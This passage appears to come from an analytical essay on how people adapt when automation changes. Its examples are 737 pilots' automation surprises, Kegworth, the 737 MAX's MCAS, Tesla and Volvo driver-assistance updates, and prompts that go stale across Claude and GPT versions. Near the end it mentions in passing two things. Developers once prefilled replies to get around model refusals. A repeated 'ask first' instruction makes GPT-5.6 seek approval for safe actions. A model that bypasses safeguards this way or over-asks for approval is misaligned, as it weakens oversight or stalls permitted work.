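Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. The aircraft has a flight management system, a computer that can follow a programmed route and altitude plan without further input. Of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire, 135 (15%) replied. Among those who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said there were modes and features they still didn't understand. Pilots who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply.

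Of the pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% agreed that it surprised them, compared with fewer than half of the others. Experience with another highly automated aircraft also seemed to help. Of the 19 pilots who had it, 42% found the automation surprising, compared with 72% of those who didn't. The group is small, but the result suggests that skills from a similar aircraft usually help more than they interfere.

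The pilots also described about 200 specific problems. The largest group concerned the mode that manages climbs and descents. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then did not start its descent at the planned point, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. The software had not changed, but the crew hadn't known that the descent depended on the cruise altitude entered in the computer.

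Another 54 reports, roughly a quarter of the total, concerned data entry, and these do involve changed software. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the flight management software. A pilot who entered an altitude restriction in the format for one version could find that another rejected it and displayed only "Invalid Entry". This often happened under time pressure, and Sarter and Woods report that it sometimes contributed to altitude violations. But these pilots switched back and forth between versions, as the steelworks operator did between his mismatched machines, so their reports don't show how long it takes to relearn a system after a single update.

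To see what pilots knew, Sarter and Woods observed ten crews in training and then tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They asked each pilot how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step, although three of them remembered it when asked directly.

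A pilot who leaves it out may be following a habit from an older aircraft or may never have learned the rule, and the test couldn't distinguish between the two. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the aircraft on scheduled flights, but this experience made a major difference on only three of the tasks. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can work around modes they don't understand, which gives them little reason to learn more.

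De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed a later questionnaire survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. An earlier paper on the same survey, *Automation surprise* by de Boer and Hurts, estimated that pilots experienced an average of about three surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every hundred flights. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

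Many surprises are brief. One pilot described programming a new approach while already on one, after which the aircraft can turn back towards the starting point. The pilot understood why this happened but was still surprised for a moment.

Pilots blamed their most recent surprise on a system malfunction in 63% of 180 cases, on their own wrong input in 24% and on a lack of knowledge in 19% (they could give more than one cause). De Boer and Dekker interpret most of the malfunctions as misunderstandings, because certified aircraft systems rarely break. This is plausible, but they did not check the individual events. A system that works as designed but differently from last month could also look broken to a pilot, and the published results don't count such cases separately.

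De Boer and Dekker also conclude that too much trust in automation is a relatively minor cause, at 12%. However, that figure is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots gave, while the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. Pilots cited too much trust in 21% of events, about the same as lack of knowledge, so the survey gives little reason to rank one above the other.

After their most recent surprise, 59% of pilots reported no change in their trust in the automation. Biswas and colleagues similarly found that most people did not revise their estimate of an AI's accuracy after a single result. But a pilot who works out what happened may have no reason to trust the system less. Pilots also said they had noticed 89% of the surprises themselves, but this figure is hard to interpret because pilots can't report surprises they never noticed.

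### Kegworth: an old belief about a new gauge

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing through 28,300 feet when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They throttled back the healthy right engine and then shut it down. The left engine lost power shortly before landing, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth in England. Forty-seven passengers died.

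The captain's explanation suggests that he relied on outdated knowledge. He told investigators that he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin. Because he believed the cabin's air came mostly from the right engine, he concluded that the right engine was at fault. According to *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), this reasoning might have applied fairly well to other aircraft the captain had flown. But on the 737-400, some of the cabin's air came from the left engine.

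Trimble, who led the official investigation, nevertheless thought it unlikely that the air conditioning had much influence on the decision. The captain ordered the first officer to throttle back only 19 seconds after the vibration began. By then he had noticed fumes in the cockpit, but nobody had told him about smoke in the cabin. When asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer had answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." Trimble thought it more likely that the captain provisionally accepted this answer. Both pilots had also taken a one-day course on the differences between the 737-300 and the 737-400, including the air conditioning.

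The captain's account of the vibration gauges is better evidence that an old belief mattered. He said he rarely looked at them because he believed they were unreliable. On older jets, the gauges often responded to vibration from outside the engines, such as from a rough runway. Operators had removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which the captain had flown until 1987. The gauges on the 737-400 filtered out vibration unrelated to the engines' rotating parts and were much more reliable, but his 737 training had not drawn his attention to the improvement.

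The left engine's vibration gauge reached the top of its scale within about two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes. It was therefore still indicating a problem with the left engine when the crew shut down the right one, just over two minutes after the vibration began. Trimble warned that many pilots of earlier jets had come to dismiss these gauges and would probably continue to do so unless someone updated their technical knowledge.

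The captain's old belief can't be the whole explanation, because the first officer missed the gauge too. He was new to jets with such gauges and so had no reason to distrust them. Neither pilot had practised an emergency in which the gauges helped to identify the failed engine. Trimble thought that a bulletin on high engine vibration, which Boeing had issued ten months earlier, should have made both pilots aware of the gauges.

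The gauges had also become harder to see, because the aircraft's new electronic display replaced full-length mechanical pointers with short rows of lights. The captain had flown this model for only 23 hours and the first officer for 53. Their airline had no simulator with the new display, so a pilot might first see an abnormal reading on it during a real emergency.

After the accident, investigators surveyed 120 pilots, more than 90% of those in the UK who had used the new display. Fewer than 10% reported any difficulty converting to it, but 64% preferred mechanical pointers. Among British Midland's pilots, 64% thought the display was poor at drawing attention to rapid changes, compared with 39% at other airlines. The accident may explain some of this gap, since the aircraft that crashed was British Midland's.

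Trimble gave the most weight to the crew's haste. The pilots acted before positively identifying the fault, contrary to their training. The combination of vibration, noise and a burning smell was also outside their experience. Disconnecting the automatic throttle just before they throttled back the right engine probably allowed the left engine to recover from its surging. The shuddering stopped as they closed the right throttle, and this coincidence misled them into concluding that they had chosen correctly.

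The pilots had later chances to discover the mistake. Passengers and three cabin attendants saw fire or sparks from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The captain began to review what had happened during the descent, but a radio call interrupted him. Kegworth is therefore good evidence that distrust learned from an old instrument can persist after the instrument improves, but much weaker evidence that this distrust caused the crash.

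### The 737 MAX: hiding a change from pilots

Boeing tried to make the 737 MAX handle like the previous 737 so that pilots would not have to relearn how to fly it. The MAX's larger engines changed how it behaved in some rare flight conditions. Albright (2019), in *Case Study Lion Air 610*, writes that Boeing added software called MCAS to deal with this without having to apply for a new type certificate or require extra pilot training.

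MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed too high an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This was supposed to make the controls respond as pilots expected, so a pilot who moved from the older model would have nothing new to learn in ordinary flying.

Boeing did not tell pilots about this extra layer. A summary of the Indonesian investigator KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) calls MCAS "undisclosed". Boeing later promised to provide more information about the system in pilot manuals, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*.

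MCAS, software added to preserve the handling of the earlier 737, also removed a familiar way for pilots to respond when the tail's automatic movements malfunctioned. Pulling back on the control column of the earlier 737 interrupted an automatic nose-down movement of the tail, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS. MCAS was designed this way because it had to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up too far, and the old cutout would have switched it off then.

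On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that all 189 people on board died. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Fortune (2018) reported that the pilots pulled back with as much as 100 pounds of force and kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes before the final dive.

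A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, the captain used two switches to cut electrical power to the tail. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019) describes the third pilot as apparently crucial. When the captain turned the power back on, the nose-down movements resumed, so he cut it again. The crew continued to their destination instead of landing as soon as possible, and the captain's report left out the nose-down movements and his use of the switches.

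AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the investigators found Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. They also found that Boeing had not fully reviewed how several warnings and effects in the cockpit might combine. NDTV reported that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed a response within three seconds, whereas both Lion Air crews took about eight. Only one of those crews crashed, so the difference in outcome must have come from what the crews did afterwards.

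Other failures contributed to the accident. Maintenance workers had miscalibrated the sensor, and MCAS relied on that sensor alone. DW reports that investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults. According to findings quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the missing entries in the aircraft's log made it harder for mechanics and the next crew to find the right response. The crew also struggled with manual flying, checklists and communication, and their trainers had seen these weaknesses before. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators also faulted the US regulator's certification of the aircraft.

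The MAX is only partly a case of pilots adapting to an old system. A pilot who trained only on the MAX would also have been surprised, because the manuals omitted MCAS, whereas a newcomer to the corrected lane-keeping aid would not have been. Old habits may have made things worse for pilots who expected pulling back on the control column to stop the tail's movement.

The case shows a danger in making a changed system feel the same. In normal flight MCAS almost never intervened, so pilots had little chance to learn about it through practice. A test comparing the new and old aircraft in ordinary conditions would have found them very similar and produced a high compatibility score. The important difference appeared when the sensor failed. A developer who adds software to preserve familiar behaviour therefore needs to test what that software does when its inputs are wrong, and whether the user's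 usual ways of stopping it still work.

On 10 March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia. Albright gives the death toll as 157, and the Los Angeles Times reported that MCAS was implicated again. The first crash had already made MCAS public, so secrecy alone can't explain the second.

Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only when they agree. A false reading can now trigger it only once, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column (a Boeing statement quoted by World of Aviation). These changes protect even a pilot who has never heard of MCAS, which better manuals could not do. Boeing kept the software that makes the MAX handle like its predecessor, so the problem lay in how the company had built and concealed that software, not necessarily in the decision to have it.

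### Why accident reports can't give a rate

Investigators know how a flight ended before they start to explain it. A vibration gauge at the top of its scale looks like an obvious clue once we know which engine failed, but the pilots saw it among many other instruments, during an emergency they thought they understood. Flight recorders can confirm the instrument readings but not what a pilot believed. The Kegworth captain explained his reasoning after the accident, when he may have been trying to make sense of a decision that took seconds. The first officer could not remember what he had seen that made him choose the right-hand engine.

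Investigators can easily find an old habit in the history of almost any experienced pilot. To show that the habit caused an error, they need evidence that a pilot without it would probably have acted differently, and an accident rarely provides this comparison. Trimble handled this problem well by comparing the captain's account with the timing of events. Quoting only the captain's explanation could have made the accident look like a much clearer example of negative transfer from outdated knowledge.

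Accident reports also leave out nearly all the changes that went well. Many pilots who distrusted the vibration gauges on older jets later moved to aircraft with better ones, and most of them presumably never had an engine failure in which that distrust mattered. Suppose old habits contributed to two accidents after a fleet changed its instruments. That would be one accident in every 10,000 flights if pilots made 20,000 flights during the relearning period, but one in every 10 million if they made 20 million. The reports on those two accidents could be the same in either case.

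Even knowing the number of flights would not show whether the change in instruments contributed to the accidents, because the accident rate might have been the same without it. Major accidents are so rare that a comparison with pilots who kept the old instruments would usually include too few of them to detect a difference.

Less serious incidents are more common, but Sarter and Woods note that pilots' reports to the US incident database cover only events severe enough to threaten safety. Their survey included smaller problems, and they found that software versions caused trouble on flights that ended safely. Official records can also be incomplete. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the captain found a response that worked but left it out of his report. Investigators reconstructed it only because the aircraft crashed the next day.

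## Driver assistance updates on public roads

Driver assistance data could provide the rates that aviation data can't, because millions of people use these systems, manufacturers update the software several times a year, and the cars log much of what happens. But manufacturers publish very little of this data, so most public evidence comes from small field studies and crash investigations.

Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist can steer a car and control its speed at the same time, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over immediately.

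### What an update can change

A software update can change almost everything a car with driver assistance does by itself, including how hard it brakes, how firmly it holds its lane and how large a gap it leaves to the car ahead. It can also change when warnings appear and what the driver must do to stop them.

After a fatal crash in 2018, Tesla released one update that helped its cars recognise faded lane markings and another that made them brake for certain unidentified objects. As Wagman reports in *Tesla crash* (2020), the braking update also changed how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a visual alert. The limit became 60 seconds at 25 mph, for example, and 10 seconds at 90 mph.

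Earlier that year, Tesla changed its brake software remotely after Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found that a Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 mph. In a new test after the update, the car stopped in 133 feet.

This fix worked, and drivers probably had little to unlearn. Few people practise emergency stops from 60 mph, and a driver who still leaves room for the old, longer stopping distance is only being more careful than necessary. Changing how strongly an electric car slows when the driver lifts her foot off the accelerator would be riskier, because drivers rely on that slowing many times on every trip.

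### How Tesla drivers learned the reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has studied how drivers adapt to partial automation. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each.

At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car displayed a silent message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If she didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car began to beep. Eventually it slowed down and blocked her from using Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

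The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. All but 72 of the reminders ended at the silent stage, and 16 ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers also responded to the silent reminders about 0.4 seconds faster. But the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel around these reminders rose by 33 percentage points, as they learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond.

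Some of the drivers' nudges of the steering wheel compensated for a poor sensor. In 52% of the cases with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when a silent reminder appeared, but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. If an update improved the sensor, these nudges would be unnecessary but harmless.

If an update made the beeps start sooner, drivers would hear more of them at first but would probably adjust quickly, since the feedback is immediate. An update that changed where the automatic steering fails without changing the reminders would be more dangerous. A driver who looks up whenever a reminder appears has learned the timing of the reminders, but she can't use it to predict when the steering is about to fail.

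Mueller and colleagues list 12 software versions that the cars ran during the study, but examining the versions' effects was beyond its scope. With only 14 drivers, they could hardly have separated those effects from ordinary learning.

### Two updates during a Volvo trial

In another IIHS study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent two Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. During the study, a dealer updated the cars' software at routine maintenance in June 2017 and again in July 2018. The researchers hadn't asked for either update, so they grouped the drivers by whether they took part before the first update, between the two, or after the second.

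The dealer's paperwork contained little information about what had changed. After the 2017 update, a researcher who knew the cars test-drove one and noticed that the automatic steering now stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as curves and exits without lane lines. The 2018 update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. Because researchers needed a test drive to discover the first change, an ordinary owner probably wouldn't have known what to look for.

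The researchers measured how often people did things that took their eyes and hands away from driving, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these activities while Pilot Assist was on, and how many hours of driving the later figures are based on.

| Group | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist hours in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 people) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
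| Between the updates (10 people) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 people) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The people who drove after both updates were distracted from the start. The better steering may have made them complacent, but the researchers had also changed whom they recruited and how they trained them. The last group did more motorway driving, and its training stressed the system's benefits, whereas earlier training had stressed the system's limits. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes Reagan as saying that the team couldn't be sure the differences came from the software.

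The increases in the other two groups are based on very little driving. The 24.7% figure comes from ten people who drove for a total of 36 minutes and were distracted for about nine of them. The increase among people who drove before the updates was also not statistically significant for these activities as a whole, although they took both hands off the wheel significantly more often.

Nobody in the trial drove both an old and a new version, so the trial can't show whether habits from the old one caused trouble with the new one. The Iowa simulator studies did give drivers an update, but the update added a feature rather than changing one they had used for weeks.

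A larger study suggests that drivers don't always become more distracted. For its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lent ten cars with various driver assistance features to 120 people for four weeks each. They drove 70,384 miles with automatic steering and speed control both active. The study found that drivers did other things at the wheel, but that this was unrelated to their use of the features. Adaptation may therefore depend on the system and its users, and researchers would have to measure it separately for each product.

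### What drivers know about their cars

Many drivers start with a poor mental model of their car's automation. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, found that drivers were often unsure how much control they had. They frequently overestimated how well the systems could handle bad conditions and complex situations. The review calls for long-term studies of how drivers adapt.

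Some owners don't know that their car has these systems. For *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars. According to a catalogue of standard equipment, all the cars had both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Yet 17.1% of owners said they didn't have adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said they didn't have lane-keeping assistance.

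The survey included only people whose cars should have had both systems, so it couldn't detect the opposite mistake of believing a car has a system that it lacks. That mistake could be more dangerous, since a driver might wait for the car to brake or steer when it can't.

Another Delft paper, *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026), used a survey of 838 drivers to examine those who didn't know whether they used a system. People aged 18 to 29, people who drove little and people without a private car were overrepresented among them.

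A driver who has never switched on adaptive cruise control has no habits to unlearn when it changes, but some lane-keeping systems nudge the wheel without the driver having chosen to use them. A driver could get used to the nudges without knowing what causes them, and a message that "lane-keeping assistance has changed" would mean nothing to her. In the Delft survey, owners who were right and confident about their equipment more often mentioned having used it, having received clear feedback in the car, or having had an explanation from the dealer, whom they don't visit for a remote update.

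### The Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every car it had made with any version of Autopilot, just over two million in the United States. Tesla's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, was that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and the remedy was a remote update.

The update made attention alerts larger on some models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autopilot for a week, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The recall also added checks for drivers who used automatic steering away from motorways or near traffic controls, Teslarati reports.

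NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, received the software. But installing an update doesn't show that it works. By May 2024, NHTSA had received more than 20 reports of crashes after the update with Autopilot on (The Washington Times, 2024). In its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating whether the remedy was effective.

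The evidence suggests that the fix was too weak. Investigators tested the cars and found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. If the timing hadn't changed, drivers who were used to it didn't have to relearn it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

Drivers' habits may have weakened the remedy in another way. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study learned within a month to respond before a reminder escalated, and owners with years of practice could apply the same skill to a larger alert. The old habit would then have kept working after an update meant to stop it, rather than causing new errors.

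NHTSA asked Tesla to compare crashes and "hands on wheel" warnings in updated cars with earlier figures. A fall in serious warnings may not mean that drivers are paying more attention. Among Mueller and colleagues' participants, these warnings fell by 64% while people took their hands off the wheel more.

The crash reports can't show whether the update helped unless they are compared with a crash figure for the same cars over the same distance with the old software.

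Tesla also released an update to address crashes on slippery roads, and NHTSA later received six reports of crashes in such conditions. Again, the simplest explanation is that the fix was too weak. But some drivers who used to switch Autopilot off in heavy rain may have left it on after the update because they thought Tesla had solved the problem, dropping a precaution they still needed. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need to know what drivers did in the rain before the update, as well as what happened in the six crashes.

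### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025, NHTSA began investigating a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars short distances with a phone app. It closed the case in April 2026, after Tesla updated the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes, mostly minor, and no injuries. An owner used to an older version could misjudge when to stop the car, but at the feature's low speeds the mistake would usually just scratch a bumper.

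NHTSA's other recent cases involve fatal crashes. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to the Straits Times report on the Katy crash, *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In September, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai that owners can add to their cars, citing five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026).

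A car could hit a stopped vehicle because the software failed to detect the vehicle and the driver wasn't watching, with no update involved. It could also happen because the driver expected the new version to brake as the earlier one always had in that situation. Investigators can't distinguish between these explanations from the number of crashes alone. They would need to know which version each car was running, when the driver received it and how the previous version had behaved.

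### Mountain View: a fault the driver knew about

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang's Tesla Model X was running on Autopilot when it left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died of his injuries.

Huang's family told investigators that, before the fatal crash, Autopilot had often steered towards the same barrier on his way to work and that he had to take control to stay in his lane. Wagman (2020), in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, checked 15 days of the car's logs and found a similar event on 27 February. With Huang's hands on the wheel, Autopilot steered 6 degrees towards the barrier, and two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way.

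The logs therefore support the family's account that the car had veered there before, but one similar event is weak evidence for their claim that it happened very often. If the fault was intermittent, Huang would have found it hard to make his correction a reliable habit.

Two weeks before the crash, Huang took the car to a service centre because a navigation problem was stopping his cruise control from working. The adviser couldn't reproduce the problem and didn't remember whether Huang had mentioned the stretch of road near the barrier, according to Mountain View Voice's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020). Huang may never have told Tesla that he was compensating for a fault there.

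The family's lawyer also wrote that Huang, a software engineer, had discussed with a friend how a patch to Autopilot had made the car veer (AP's *NTSB releases details in 2 crashes involving Tesla Autopilot*). This account is second-hand, and the lawyer's clients were suing Tesla.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering out of the lane because of its limitations, and Huang failing to respond. According to the report, he was probably distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot, and the system's poor monitoring of drivers contributed to the crash. Investigators couldn't determine exactly why the car steered left, but they suspected a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunlight and the vehicle ahead. They did not find that a software change played any part, and the Tesla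 updates described earlier came after the crash.

In the Mountain View crash, Huang knew where the car failed and how to correct it, but he was not ready when it failed again. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and he didn't brake. Even if a patch did introduce the fault, his knowledge was not outdated, because the fault was still there on the day of the crash. The driver in the lane-keeping example, by contrast, goes on correcting a fault that an update has removed.

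### The missing data

No public dataset links crashes to the software version a car was running and the time since its last update. Without both, a crash caused by a habit the driver formed on an earlier version looks like any other crash with driver assistance on. To compare crash rates, researchers also need to know how far people drove with each version.

US investigators have raised part of this problem for years. The NTSB's report on a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), covered event recorders and exposure data for automated cars. After the Mountain View crash, the board again listed the need for recording requirements among its safety issues.

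US regulators reported that crash rates in Tesla cars fell by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* (2019) challenged this figure, which depends on how far the cars had travelled before and after the installation. Even if the figure were correct, it would measure the effect of adding Autosteer, not the effect of later changes on people who already used it.

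A manufacturer could measure that effect by releasing an update in stages, much like the experiment proposed earlier for people who use AI at work. Experienced drivers and new customers would each get the old or the new version at random. Researchers would count crashes and dangerous events, such as sudden takeovers and lane departures, each week after the update.

Suppose the results for the first week, in dangerous events per 100,000 miles, were as follows.

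| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers | 10 | 14 |
| New drivers | 20 | 15 |

The update helps new drivers, who have five fewer events, but experienced drivers have four more. The effect of old habits is the difference between these changes:

(14 − 10) − (15 − 20) = 9 events per 100,000 miles.

This assumes that, without their old habits, experienced drivers would also have had five fewer events. If the update had cut their events by a quarter, as it did for new drivers, they would have had 7.5, and the effect of old habits would be 6.5. Either way, if the cause is a relearning period, this effect should shrink over the following weeks. A fix that was too weak would have left both groups' event counts about the same, and an update that was worse for everyone would have raised both counts.

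Researchers could detect only large effects from crashes alone, even in a huge fleet. Suppose a million cars have the new version and a million have the old one, each car drives 50 miles a week with the system on, and there is one crash per million miles. Each half of the fleet would have about 50 crashes a week. If the update doubled the rate, the researchers would see about 100 crashes with the new version and 50 with the old, which is unlikely to be chance. If it raised the rate by a fifth, they would see about 60 and 50, and chance often produces a gap that large.

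The study would therefore also need data on more common dangerous events, and the researchers would have to check that these events predict crashes. A sudden takeover, for example, might mean that the car made a mistake or that a careful driver intervened early. The researchers would also need to know who was driving. A car's log may show that it was updated three weeks ago, but if two people share the car, one of them may be using the new version for the first time.

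## What happened when AI assistants changed version

People who use AI models write many of their habits into their prompts, including corrections for the faults of particular models, whereas a driver's habits leave little trace in a car's logs. Developers also publish advice on what to change when a new version arrives. This advice shows how adaptations go out of date, although developers rarely publish the tests behind it.

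### An instruction for a model that rarely used its tools

AI models can use tools, such as a web search or a program that opens files, but they have to decide when a request calls for one. Older Claude models, made by Anthropic, sometimes failed to use a tool when they should have. Users responded by adding emphatic lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request.

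According to the November 2026 text of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models. An emphatic instruction to use a tool may therefore make them use it too often. The remedy is to write a plain "Use this tool when..." instead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of every 100 requests need a web search. With a plain instruction, the old model runs a search for only 20 of those 40, so it makes 20 mistakes. With an emphatic instruction, it runs a search for 38 of them and for 2 requests that don't need one, so it makes 4 mistakes. The new model makes 2 mistakes with the plain instruction, but with the emphatic one it runs a search for all 40 and for 30 requests that don't need one. After the update, a newcomer who writes the plain instruction therefore gets 2 mistakes instead of 20, while an experienced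 user who keeps the emphatic one gets 30 instead of 4.

This is the lane-keeping example in writing, with milder consequences. A needless search costs time and money but seldom makes an answer wrong.

Other instructions written for older models can cause different problems in newer ones. Many users told older Claude models to avoid bullet points and bold text. Claude Fable 5.1 already formats its answers less, so Anthropic warns that a long instruction of this kind can suppress structure the content needs, such as numbered steps in installation instructions. Asking a model to check its work before finishing catches errors on most Claude models. Claude Opus 5 already does this well without being asked, so the same request can make it check too much, which adds cost and delay.

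Two models that people use in the same year can require opposite corrections. Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers than its predecessors, and Anthropic advises users to ask it to be concise. Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates during long tasks, and Anthropic advises removing any request to keep those updates brief.

Some old techniques fail obviously. Developers used to write the first few words of Claude's reply themselves, to skip an introduction or get around a needless refusal. Models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject such requests with an error message, so developers find out on the first attempt. By contrast, an emphatic instruction about tools still runs without an error. Besnard and Cacitti recommended blocking an old movement when a control changes, and the error message similarly blocks an old way of prompting.

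Another outdated instruction can send a user back to an older model. People often asked earlier models to write out their reasoning to get better answers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions to reproduce the model's internal reasoning can trigger a refusal. Products set up to handle refusals may then have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead.

### Anthropic's cuts to its own instructions

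Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Thariq Shihipar reported that the company had removed over 80% of the tool's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Under an old rule, the model was supposed to write no comments (notes in a program for the people who read it) by default, and never more than one short line. Shihipar explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted this rule even though it was wrong for complex code that needed a longer explanation. Under the new prompt, the model is supposed to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

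The old rules also clashed with instructions from other sources. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Some of these instructions came from the system prompt, others from the user or from saved files. The model usually inferred what the user wanted, but this took more effort.

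*Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, an outside count by The Product Compass, found that the prompt for Claude Opus fell from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69% cut) and to 514 with it off (an 81% cut). Only the second cut matches Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic's result shows that its newer models didn't need most of the old rules on coding tests, but not that the rules were harmful. It also gives little assurance about rare disasters. Shihipar writes that Anthropic originally gave such strong guidance to prevent outcomes like deleted files. Tests can easily miss errors that rare, as with the pilots' simulated engine failures.

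### What OpenAI and Google advise

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly tells developers not to carry over every old instruction. Earlier models needed more help to stay on track, so old prompts often spell out each step, which can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI wants developers to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job. OpenAI also recommends keeping words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions, such as safety rules.

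That distinction is harder to make in an old prompt if nobody recorded the reasons for its rules. A developer might think "never delete a file without asking" was added only to correct one model's mistakes, and remove a protection the product still needs.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 gives shorter answers than GPT-5.5, so a "Be concise" instruction kept from an older prompt can make them too short. Repeating the instruction "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions.

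In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. This is better evidence of harm than Anthropic's result, because scores rose when the instructions were removed. However, OpenAI doesn't report how the two sets of prompts performed on an older model. Repeated instructions may have been a bad idea on older models too, in which case users hadn't adapted to those models by writing them. To find out, OpenAI would have to run both sets on both models, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generators.

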